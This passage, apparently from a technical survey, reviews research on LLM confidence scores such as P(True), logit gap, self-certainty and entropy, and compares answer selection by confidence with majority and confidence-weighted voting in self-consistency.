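Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on about 17,000 questions from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Each model generated 30 responses per question. The researchers got P(True) and the stated ratings by adding a short prompt after each finished response, so all the methods scored the same responses.

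Each score was first rescaled with one fitted parameter to improve its calibration. Calibration was then measured by expected calibration error, which groups responses with similar scores and averages the difference between each group's average score and its accuracy.

| Score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
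| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The 0-or-1 rating had by far the lowest calibration error, but it was barely better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question. It was also the least useful score for weighting votes, while P(True) was the most useful.

A score can have a low calibration error because it hardly varies. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time and every response gets a score of 0.7, the calibration error is zero, but the score can't rank the responses. A 0-or-1 rating that is nearly always 1 would behave much like this after rescaling. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), and it also depends on how well a score separates right from wrong responses. The 0-to-100 rating had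 the best Brier score, and P(True) had the second best.

Even 62.3 per cent is a weak signal for picking one response out of several. It means a correct response outscores an incorrect one in about five pairs out of eight. If one correct response competed with four incorrect ones, and both kinds of score followed bell curves of equal width, the correct response would have the highest score just under a third of the time, compared with a fifth by chance.

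The percentage also gives some questions more weight than others, because it counts every pair of a correct and an incorrect response equally. A question with 15 correct responses out of 30 contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 correct contributes 29. Zhou and colleagues weight questions equally, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

### Four scores on five reasoning models

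Zhou and colleagues tested newer models: two from the Qwen3 family, two from Google's Gemma 4 family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The questions came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. They applied four scores to the same responses, averaging each score over all the tokens. They then averaged the results over models and datasets, with equal weight for each.

| Score | Within questions | Across questions |
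|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Discrimination was higher across questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, though the difference was statistically clear in only 34. The within-question averages for entropy and maximum log-probability depend heavily on one model, Gemma 4-E4B, for which both scores reached 0.67. For the other four models they averaged 0.50 and 0.49, no better than chance.

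The logit gap's performance within questions also varied between models, from 0.67 for Qwen3-8B to 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B, where all four scores were close to chance. A score that works on one model may therefore not work on another. Logit gap and self-certainty did best overall. Both depend heavily on the improbable tokens, and the study doesn't establish why those tokens would be informative.

Part of the difference between the two columns comes from which questions each measure includes. Cross-question discrimination includes questions that a model always or never gets right, which are probably the easiest to rank, while within-question discrimination has to leave them out. When the researchers used only questions with both correct and incorrect responses, the cross-question figure for logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its remaining lead over the within-question figure could have been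 due to chance. For entropy and maximum log-probability, the cross-question figure was still clearly higher.

A separate check applied the same measure within and across questions, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The correct response had the larger logit gap in 80.1 per cent of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3 per cent of pairs from the same question. The figure for all pairs combined was 79.9 per cent, because about 99 per cent of them came from different questions. Reporting only a pooled AUROC can therefore make a score look much better at choosing answers than it is.

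### Averages that mostly measure fluent text

The results are poor partly because the score is averaged over the whole response, and most of the response is not the answer. In Bahuguna's GPQA study, a response averaged 602 tokens, and only one of them was the letter of the chosen option. If the model were completely undecided between two options, that token's entropy would be 0.69 nats, which would raise the average over the whole response by only about 0.001 nats.

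Bahuguna measured the entropy of 2,560 responses to 40 questions. It averaged 0.2232 nats over all tokens, 0.2237 without the answer token, and 0.0536 for the answer token alone. A recalculation over all stored responses showed the same pattern. The average over all tokens therefore measures how predictable the prose is and contains almost no information about the choice of option.

Predictable text can also be bad. Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B problems from the MATH dataset and compared correct responses, incorrect responses and responses with no answer. The responses with no answer tended to have lower perplexity, and many of them had stopped early or kept repeating themselves. Repetition makes each token easy to predict, which raises the average probability and so lowers perplexity. The responses with no answer scored low on self-certainty.

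In another test with the same model, every score except self-certainty tended to be higher for longer responses. This bias is unhelpful because longer chains of reasoning are more often wrong, an assumption on which the length-weighted vote in the earlier section on decoding settings is based.

In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether confidence scores depend on the logic of a response or only on its wording. They generated ten responses per question with three small models on five benchmarks and chose the response with the highest confidence. They averaged the results over three scores: self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy. Then they recalculated the scores after breaking the links between reasoning steps. In one version, the model scored each sentence without access to the earlier ones. In another, they shuffled the sentences, and in a third, they used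 the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B to compute the probabilities. If the scores depended on sound reasoning, each of these changes should have made the choices much worse.

| Accuracy of the chosen response | Original scores | Sentences scored separately | Sentences shuffled | Small scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average | 51.8% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 32.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% | 28.3% |
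| Phi-3.5-mini, average | 32.4% | 32.1% | 34.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond only | 52.0% | 45.5% | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Most of the averages fell by only a few points, and shuffling the sentences even improved the choices for Phi-3.5-mini. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure local fluency and how familiar the text is. The last row of the table fits this conclusion less well. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B lost more than 6 points when it scored the sentences separately and 19 with the small scoring model. It lost almost nothing on MATH-500, but its accuracy was about 95 per cent, so choosing responses badly could lower it only slightly.

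The exact numbers also call for caution. The paper's text reports an average loss of less than 1 per cent, but many of the losses in its tables are larger. Accuracy on GSM8K is between 30 and 36 per cent in one table and about 90 per cent in another. Also, a loss of two points is not small if choosing by confidence gained only a few points over a random choice. The results support the claim that fluency makes up much of these scores, but not the claim that reasoning has no effect on them.

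### Answer tokens that are almost always certain

Measuring confidence only at the answer token keeps the surrounding prose from diluting the score. Bahuguna drew 64 new samples from Qwen2.5-7B for each of the 198 questions and recorded the answer-token margin. The model was nearly certain of the letter in most samples, including those that disagreed with the majority.

Before looking at 69 of the questions, Bahuguna predicted that dissenting samples would have a median margin above 15 nats and that more than 60 per cent would exceed 10 nats. The median was at least 20.4 nats, which corresponds to odds of more than 700 million to one, and at least 75.5 per cent exceeded 10 nats. Because the score is this high for almost every sample, it is little help in deciding which ones to trust.

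The margins are probably high because the reasoning has already settled the answer. Once the model has worked out that a reaction produces the compound in option C, C is the only natural way to finish the response. In another sample, the model may make an early error, arrive at option B and write B just as confidently. The uncertainty is in which chain of reasoning the model writes, and that has been resolved by the last token. Bahuguna infers this from the high margins and did not observe when the answer became fixed.

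The comparison of correct and incorrect samples shows the difference between ranking questions and ranking answers again:

| Samples with a margin above 10 nats | Difference between correct and incorrect samples | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions pooled | +5.9 points | +1.6 to +9.9 |
| Within the same question | −1.4 points | −5.0 to +2.1 |

Across the benchmark, 82.0 per cent of correct samples and 76.2 per cent of incorrect ones had a margin above 10 nats, so the margin carries some information about correctness. Among samples for the same question, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Bahuguna notes that a more complicated rule might still help, such as one that combines the margin with agreement or uses only extreme values. These results come from a single model, because the planned repetition with a second one had too many unfinished responses.

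### Differences between tokens, questions and temperatures

Zhou and colleagues found that punctuation, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average confidence than ordinary words, for all five models and all four scores. Suppose the average logit gap is 14 for words and 18 for symbols. A response with 20 per cent symbols would score 14.8, and one with 40 per cent would score 15.6, even if both were equally likely to be correct.

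A token's probability also depends on its position within a word. Many long words consist of several tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict from the beginning. After "photosyn", for example, there is little doubt about the rest. Leaving these later tokens out of the average helped with some models and datasets but not with others.

The relation between confidence and correctness also depends on the difficulty of the question. Wu and colleagues compared the average entropy of correct and incorrect responses by Qwen3-4B to AIME 2025 problems. At a temperature of 1.0, correct responses clearly tended to have lower entropy on an easy problem, but not reliably on a hard problem with only 2 correct responses out of 1,024. Two responses are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that choosing the lowest entropy can miss a rare correct answer. Averaged over the whole exam, correct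 responses had lower entropy at higher temperatures, but easy problems dominate that average, so it does not show what happens on hard ones.

Temperature can reverse the relation between entropy and correctness. On problems that the model could solve fairly often, correct responses had higher entropy than incorrect ones at low temperatures and lower entropy at high temperatures. This makes confidence harder to use in a pool of samples from several temperatures. Average entropy also rises with temperature, so choosing the lowest-entropy response from such a pool would favour low-temperature samples, whether or not they are more often right.

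### When the model's own judgement fails

P(True) did best in the comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues, but it can fail badly. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested it with the small model Qwen3-1.7B at an unusually high temperature of 1.5. They generated 128 responses to each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, divided them into groups of eight and took each group's majority answer. P(True) predicted whether that answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In the quarter of groups with the highest P(True), 32.1 per cent of the majority answers were correct, compared with 35.4 per cent across all groups.

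Averaging P(True) over the eight responses in a group raised the AUROC to 0.61. Averaging reduces random noise, but noise alone would not push a useful score below 0.5, so the reversal remains unexplained. Sakai and colleagues regard the failure as specific to this model and setting. Their figures pool groups from different questions, so they don't measure how well P(True) works for choosing among responses to the same question.

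Stated confidence is often the only score available for a commercial model, but it can be a poor guide to the probability the model gives its answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared these ratings with the probability each model gave its chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

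Token probabilities can mislead too, so a low correlation doesn't show which of the two scores is wrong. But the ratings were also poorly calibrated, with an average error of 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for the base models they came from. Smaller base models often rated everything about 8 or 10, which makes it hard to rank answers by their ratings. Adding praise or criticism to the prompt could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

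### How reinforcement learning changes confidence

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, training with this reward encourages guessing when the model is uncertain, and can concentrate most of the probability on a single output.

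Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose that for one type of question, answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and answer B the other 40 per cent, and nothing in the question shows which is right. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that gives A and B in those proportions earns an average of $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, while a model that always answers A earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model to give A a probability of nearly 100 per cent, although A is right only 60 per cent of the time. The vote share would be as misleading as the token probabilities, because nearly all the samples would agree.

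Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that this kind of training makes models far too confident in wrong answers. Training can counter this by having the model state a probability and adding a penalty for bad calibration, such as the Brier score. If an answer is right 60 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a stated probability of 0.6 and 0.40 for a stated probability of 1, so the accurate probability has the lower penalty. But Ma and colleagues show mathematically that improving accuracy and improving calibration can require conflicting changes to the model's weights. Their method trains reasoning and confidence separately. On mathematics and programming tasks, it matched the accuracy of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

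The reward used in training also affects confidence scores. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares rewards that depend on both the stated confidence and whether the answer is correct. Some of these rewards favoured overconfidence and others underconfidence, and the trained models tended to err in the same direction. The same confidence score can therefore correspond to different accuracy in two models, and a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other.

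These studies concern calibration, which differs from ranking sampled answers to one question. A model could be overconfident in every answer and still be slightly more confident in the correct ones. Sakai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain why P(True) failed for Qwen3-1.7B, but they didn't test this.

### Where the scores do carry information

Which part of a response is most useful for measuring confidence depends on what the score is for. Zhou and colleagues calculated the logit gap over different parts of each response. The gap over the opening tokens was almost useless for telling right from wrong answers to the same question, but it helped identify which questions the model tended to get right. Its ability to distinguish between questions largely levelled off after about 1,000 tokens, often well before the response was complete.

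Among responses to the same question, confidence at the end of the response distinguished correct from incorrect ones slightly better than confidence over the whole response. The average AUROC was 0.633 for the answer tokens alone, compared with 0.615 for the whole response. The answer tokens did best for four of the five models, but for Gemma 4-E4B the text after the reasoning did better. Even with an AUROC of 0.633, the incorrect response has the higher score in more than a third of pairs containing one correct and one incorrect response.

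This seems to conflict with Bahuguna's finding that the answer token carries no detectable information within a question, but the two studies measured different things. Bahuguna compared the chosen letter with the next best option in a model without separate reasoning, while Zhou and colleagues compared it with the twentieth most probable token in reasoning models. The gap to a very improbable token may vary even when the gap between the options no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. No test on the same responses has settled this.

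*PiCSAR* (2026) adds the log-probabilities of the reasoning and the final answer, and finds that both tend to be higher when the reasoning is correct. Easy questions with high scores can produce this difference, so it doesn't by itself show how well the score separates answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues have evidence that confidence reflects more than fluency. People reading the responses were significantly more likely to find signs of poor reasoning in those the model had given low confidence.

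A method that takes more compute measures whether the model reaches the same answer again. Bahuguna describes an experiment by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut off chains of reasoning partway and had the model write new endings. Correct chains led back to their original answer more often than incorrect ones did. The within-question AUROC was above chance in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.54 to 0.80. This fits the idea that the uncertainty lies in the reasoning and has mostly disappeared by the answer token. But every new ending uses tokens that the program could use for more votes instead.

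## Voting compared with picking the most confident answer

When both methods use the same samples, a majority vote is usually more accurate than picking the answer with the highest confidence score. The gap tends to grow with the number of samples, because a vote uses every answer while picking by confidence depends only on the highest score. Picking by confidence can still do better when there are very few samples, when the confidence measure is unusually good, or when the model's most common answer is wrong.

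### Results on the same samples

In the original self-consistency experiments from 2022, choosing answers by log-probability helped much less than voting. Later studies used better confidence scores, and voting still outperformed them.

Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True), the best of their four scores at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. From the 30 responses stored for each question, they drew 500 random sets of 5 and 500 of 10. On each set, they compared majority voting with picking the response with the highest P(True). Picking by P(True) was 1.9 per cent less accurate than voting with 5 samples and 4.5 per cent less accurate with 10. These losses are relative, so if voting were right on 70 per cent of questions, they would amount to about 1.3 and 3.2 percentage points.

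Picking the most confident answer improved only slightly with more samples. On average, picking from 5 samples was as accurate as a majority vote over 4.5, and picking from 10 was as accurate as a vote over 5.4.

Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty and perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B on four benchmarks. LiveBench-Math contains math problems published after the model's release, and in CRUXEval-O the model must predict the output of short Python programs.

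| Benchmark | Samples | Majority vote | Highest self-certainty | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 22.5% | 20.9% | 20.4% |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 26.3% | 22.0% | 18.3% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 89.4% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| GSM8K | 64 | 91.0% | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| MATH | 8 | 58.6% | 54.6% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 64 | 63.4% | 56.7% | 52.0% |
| CRUXEval-O | 8 | 47.6% | 45.4% | 44.7% |
| CRUXEval-O | 64 | 50.4% | 45.8% | 45.1% |

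Voting was the most accurate method in every row. Its lead over self-certainty grew with the number of samples on three benchmarks and stayed at 2.1 points on GSM8K. Selection by perplexity became less accurate with more samples on the two harder mathematics sets.

On MATH, Kang and colleagues also averaged the self-certainty of all the samples that gave the same answer, then returned the answer with the highest average. This method was right 46.9 per cent of the time with 8 samples and 32.9 per cent with 64, compared with 49.1 per cent for a single sample. The average doesn't reflect how many samples gave an answer, so a wrong answer that one sample gave with a high score can beat a correct answer that 40 samples gave with mixed scores. Larger sets contain more of these one-off wrong answers.

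Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 256 responses per question from five newer reasoning models:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.41% | 81.40% | 71.32% | 78.71% |
| Highest self-certainty | 80.94% | 71.53% | 69.07% | 73.85% |

A vote over only 32 responses averaged 78.27 per cent, which beat picking the most confident of 256. Picking by confidence lost by nearly 10 points on AIME 2025, but that exam has only 30 problems, so confident wrong responses to three or four of them could explain most of the difference.

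### Why the vote gains more from extra samples

A simple model of the scores shows how the vote can pull ahead. The numbers in this illustration don't come from an experiment. Suppose the scores of wrong samples follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, and the scores of correct samples follow the same curve shifted upwards by $\delta$. All the scores are independent. The highest of $k$ such scores also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by a further $\log k$. If $k$ of $n$ samples are correct, comparing the best correct score with the best wrong one gives

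$$\Pr(\text{top-scored sample is correct})=\frac{kr}{kr+n-k}$$

where $r=e^{\delta}$. With one correct and one wrong sample this is $r/(r+1)$, which is the within-question discrimination, or AUC. Therefore $r=\text{AUC}/(1-\text{AUC})$. In effect, each correct sample holds $r$ tickets in a lottery for the top score and each wrong sample holds one.

An AUC of 0.62, about what Taubenfeld and colleagues measured for P(True), gives $r=1.63$. With ten samples, picking the most confident answer is then right 71 per cent of the time when six samples are correct and 52 per cent when four are. If all the wrong samples agree, voting is always right with six correct samples and always wrong with four. On a benchmark made up of these two kinds of question, voting is more accurate overall if more than about 64 per cent of the questions have six correct samples.

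If the first kind makes up 80 per cent, the vote scores 80 per cent and selection scores 67 per cent. Selection would need an AUC of about 0.76 to match the vote. The highest average AUC that Zhou and colleagues found for any part of a response was 0.651, for the final 5 per cent of its tokens.

The formula depends on the share of correct samples, not their number, so selecting by confidence soon stops improving as samples are added. The next table applies the same model, again with an AUC of 0.62, to yes-or-no questions where each sample has a 60 or 40 per cent chance of being correct.

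| Samples | 60% chance: vote | 60% chance: selection | 40% chance: vote | 40% chance: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 68% | 35% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 69% | 32% | 50% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% | 25% | 51% |
| 41 | 90% | 71% | 10% | 52% |

With three samples, picking the most confident answer works better than voting on both kinds of question. With 11 samples, voting is ahead on the easier questions, and with 41 it leads by 19 points. Picking the most confident answer remains much better on the harder questions, where extra votes only reinforce the wrong answer.

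Real scores may have a different shape. If the scores of correct and wrong samples followed normal distributions of equal width, picking the most confident answer would keep improving slowly as more samples were drawn. If the scores of wrong samples varied more than those of correct ones, it would eventually get worse, because the highest scores would increasingly belong to wrong samples.

Even a rare kind of error can make picking the most confident answer unreliable. Suppose 1 per cent of samples are wrong but have extremely high confidence scores. A set of 8 samples contains at least one of them 8 per cent of the time, and a set of 64 does 47 per cent of the time. Picking the most confident answer returns the error whenever one is present, whereas in majority voting these errors make up only about 1 per cent of the votes.

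Such errors appear in few of the pairs that AUROC compares, so they would hardly change it. A score can therefore rank typical pairs fairly well and still put an error at the very top. This could explain why, in Zhou and colleagues' results, selection lost by far the most on AIME 2025, even though self-certainty had a higher within-question AUROC there (0.638) than on AIME 2024 (0.623) or GPQA Diamond (0.583).

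### Using confidence only to break ties

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tried using P(True) only to break ties in the majority vote. This was 1.3 per cent more accurate than the plain vote with 5 samples and 0.7 per cent more accurate with 10, again in relative terms, whereas using P(True) to pick from all the samples had lowered accuracy.

Two differences probably explain this. A tie-breaker can't overturn a clear majority, so one outlying answer with high confidence has no effect on most questions. The tie-breaker also compared the combined scores of all the samples that gave each tied answer, so a single extreme score matters less.

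The gain is smaller with 10 samples partly because ties are less common. Voting over 5 samples with the tie-breaker matched a plain vote over 6.8 samples, and voting over 10 with it matched a plain vote over 13.9. Weighting every vote by P(True) gained 1.6 per cent with 5 samples and 1.1 per cent with 10, so with 5 samples breaking ties alone provided most of the benefit.

### When selection can win

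With two samples, a vote is no better than a single answer, and any score that tends to rank right answers above wrong ones on the same question will improve on it. With four samples, the methods can still be close. Kang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on the medium-difficulty problems in MATH. With four samples, the vote was right 83.6 per cent of the time and self-certainty selection 83.3 per cent. With 64, the figures were 87.6 and 84.1 per cent. They ran this experiment only once, so the 0.3-point difference with four samples could easily be chance.

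A large vote always fails when the most common answer is wrong, so picking by confidence can help most on those questions, provided the confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones there. In Bahuguna's GPQA study, where voting hurt on most questions, the answer-token margin did not detectably separate right from wrong samples of the same question. Picking by such a score is close to picking at random, which was still less accurate on average than voting.

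Majority voting is more accurate when the wrong samples disagree with each other, but this makes no difference to picking the most confident answer. In the Gumbel example with four correct samples out of ten, the vote is wrong if the other six agree and right if no wrong answer appears more than three times. Picking the most confident answer has a 52 per cent chance of being right in both cases. Voting therefore works best on questions with many possible wrong answers and worst on yes-or-no questions.

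#### Better scores

Scores that need training can match or beat the vote. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests a probe, a small model trained to score an answer from the language model's internal activations. With 32 samples per question from Qwen3-14B, the results on four sets of factual questions were close:

| Questions | Highest probe score | Majority vote | At least one correct sample |
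|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQ | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 7.4% | 7.7% | – |

The probe's figure for TriviaQA equals the best result from any of the model's 40 layers. Probes on other layers scored as low as 74.8 per cent, so the probe's small lead on TriviaQA depends on the choice of layer. Both methods also got many questions wrong even though the samples included a correct answer.

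A separate model can choose answers better than voting when it was trained for the task. Kang and colleagues tested a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution. On GSM8K, choosing the best of 64 responses by its scores gave the right answer 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 91.0 per cent for voting. On CRUXEval-O, a code benchmark, the same method was right 48.6 per cent of the time and voting 50.4 per cent. With a second reward model, which scores only complete responses, accuracy on CRUXEval-O fell from 42.0 per cent with 8 samples to 39.6 per cent with 64. Both figures are below the 42.9 per cent accuracy of a single sample.

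Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, found a similar contrast with up to 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting answers by stable rank, a single score computed from the model's internal activations, was clearly less accurate than voting, and its accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. A small ranking program that combined five measures beat voting. With 99 samples, its relative gains in accuracy were 6.8 per cent on the factual questions in PopQA, 8.0 per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 3.6 per cent on MATH-500. Accuracy on PopQA was about a third, so the gain there was roughly 2 percentage points.

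One of the five measures compares how many samples gave an answer with how many gave the most common answer, so the ranker extends the vote more than it replaces it. The others are the answer's length, its similarity to the other answers and two measures of how consistent the reasoning is. The ranker needs training questions with known answers, preferably of the same type as the questions it will be used on. Its average score on MATH-500 across sample sizes was 59.8 per cent after training on mathematics but 49.9 per cent after training on HotpotQA.

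#### Answers that rarely match

Picking the most confident answer has a clear practical advantage over voting when answers, such as programs, can't be compared directly. On LiveCodeBench, Kang and colleagues found that picking programs by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models they tried, and the gain grew with the number of samples. Asking the model to choose the most consistent program did worse than greedy decoding with Llama-3.1-8B, though it helped with the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. It is still possible to vote on the programs' outputs, but that requires suitable test inputs.

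*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents that carry out long tasks. Their samples rarely agree exactly, so one method supplements the sparse votes with the likelihood of each action. For ordinary text, voting is weak partly because it relies on exact matching. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) points out that exact matching treats answers with similar meanings as unrelated, and proposes choosing the answer closest to the centre of them all instead. If selection beats an exact vote on free-form answers, it is therefore worth also trying a vote that merges equivalent answers.

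### Compared with a single greedy run

Voting requires several samples, so its accuracy should be compared with that of a single answer as well as with that of picking the most confident answer. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B was right 48.0 per cent of the time with greedy decoding, 58.6 per cent with 8 votes and 63.4 per cent with 64. Moving from greedy decoding to 8 votes added 10.6 points and used about eight times as many generated tokens. Another eightfold increase added only 4.8 points. The samples can run in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer, but still pays for all of them.

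Greedy decoding is also not always the right baseline. The small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 77.5 per cent with greedy decoding and about 81 per cent with a single random sample. A vote over four samples was therefore 6.1 points better than greedy decoding, but only 2.5 points better than a single sample. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse order on GSM8K, scoring 84.0 per cent with greedy decoding and 82.1 per cent with one sample.

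Kang and colleagues' single-sample figures also have an advantage, because they use the first sample that contains a readable answer and skip any before it. On LiveBench-Math, this method scored 17.7 per cent and greedy decoding 12.2 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the extra attempts, which would take much less compute than a full vote if the program made them only when needed.

The best-known figures for self-consistency are PaLM-540B's GSM8K scores with one sample and with a vote over 40 samples, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists side by side. It would be misleading to compare the voted score with another model's single-run score and conclude that PaLM was the better model.

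### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test applies every method to the same stored samples. Otherwise, one method may get better responses by chance. Gui and colleagues note that a fixed pool also lets researchers compare different numbers of votes without generating new samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged over many subsets of their pool, which keeps the result from depending on which samples came first.

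Because the methods use the same samples, only the questions on which they disagree help show which is better. Sakai and colleagues tested a method in which uncertain groups of samples pass some of their voting weight to groups with similar reasoning. Among 8,099 MMLU-Pro questions without an overwhelming majority, only the new method was right on 366, and only the vote was right on 185. If the methods were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely (McNemar's test).

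The new method's lead of 2.2 points in that study is statistically clear, but it may be larger than the lead it would have over a well-implemented vote. The baseline took a vote among the winners of 16 groups of eight samples, instead of counting all 128 samples at once. It also treated every tie as a wrong answer, although a random choice would have got some of those ties right.

Comparisons should give each method the same number of tokens, not just the same number of samples. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one method that stops early averaged 26 samples per question but generated 2.9 times as many tokens as a fixed vote over 32 samples, presumably because it spent most of its samples on questions with long responses. Their token counts include responses without a valid answer, which users also have to pay for.

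The amount of computation needed for the confidence score also matters. Scores based on token probabilities need almost no extra computation. P(True) adds about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token per response, which is negligible if the system has cached its computations for the response. Otherwise, the model has to read the whole response again.

Each result also needs a confidence interval, calculated by resampling questions. Drawing 256 responses to each of 30 AIME problems gives a precise result for those 30 problems, but is weak evidence of how the method would do on others. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead resampled from a pool of about 150,000 combinations of model and question. Each question appears in that pool nine times, once for each model, and a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Their published intervals for weighted voting, such as a gain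 of 1.32 to 1.43 per cent, are therefore probably too narrow.

The random seed can also affect a comparison's conclusions. Bahuguna used 20 different seeds to repeat an earlier comparison of ways to estimate accuracy from a few samples. The three original conclusions held for only 8, 14 and 14 of the seeds, and he now labels all three unsupported.

Researchers should choose thresholds and other settings on different questions from those they use to report accuracy. Taubenfeld and colleagues set aside a tenth of their data for this, and Zhou and colleagues used a separate mathematics competition. Bahuguna reports choosing an entropy threshold from 40 candidates on the same questions he used to measure its accuracy. He also calculated how accurate voting could be with the ideal number of samples for each question. Choosing that number on half of the samples and measuring accuracy on the other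 half lowered the result by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. An error of that size would be enough to reverse several of the comparisons between voting and selection.

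## Votes weighted or filtered by confidence

A weighted vote is a majority vote in which more confident samples count for more. Some methods also discard the least confident samples before counting. On the same samples, the better methods are often about one percentage point more accurate than a plain vote. Larger gains have mostly come from settings tuned to each model. Keeping only the most confident samples has sometimes made the vote much less accurate.

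### One rule with two extremes

If sample $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ and has the weight $w_i$, a weighted vote returns the answer $a$ with the largest total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

Equal weights make this an ordinary majority vote. If one sample has nearly all the weight, its answer wins however many samples disagree.

Taubenfeld and colleagues built a method called Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC) that can move between these extremes. It turns the confidence scores $c_i$ into weights with the softmax function:

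$$w_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(c_j/T)}$$

This temperature $T$ affects only the weights and is separate from the temperature used to generate the text. As $T$ grows, the weights become equal, which gives plain voting. As $T$ approaches zero, the sample with the highest score gets all the weight, which gives highest-confidence selection.

In the invented example of Henry's bike trip from the first section, four of the ten samples gave the correct answer, 25. Three gave 40, and one of those three had the highest score.

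| $T$ | Weight of 25 | Weight of 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 40% | 30% | 25 |
| 1 | 42% | 32% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 49% | 44% | 25 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 54% | 40 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 95% | 40 |

The winner changes at a $T$ of about 0.074. A low temperature hurts here because the most confident sample is wrong. On another question, it could select a correct answer that few samples gave, so the best $T$ depends on how reliable the scores are.

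### Fewer samples for the same accuracy

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how many plain votes it took to match a weighted vote, averaged over their nine models and four benchmarks:

| Score used for the weights | Plain votes that match 5 weighted votes | Plain votes that match 10 weighted votes | Relative accuracy gain with 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 0.2% |
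| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Response probability | 6.5 | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.1% |

When votes were weighted by P(True), 10 samples were as accurate as 18.6 samples with plain voting, a reduction of 46 per cent. The true reduction may be somewhat larger, because the researchers recorded the number of plain samples as 31 whenever 30 did not match the accuracy of the weighted vote.

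The accuracy gain of 1.1 per cent and the saving of nearly half the votes are two measures of the same result. Plain voting improves so slowly after the first few samples that it needs many extra votes to match even a small gain. On GSM8K, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy by only 0.6 per cent, yet 10 weighted votes matched 21.2 plain ones. On the harder MATH problems, it raised accuracy by 2.0 per cent, but 10 weighted votes matched only 15.2 plain ones.

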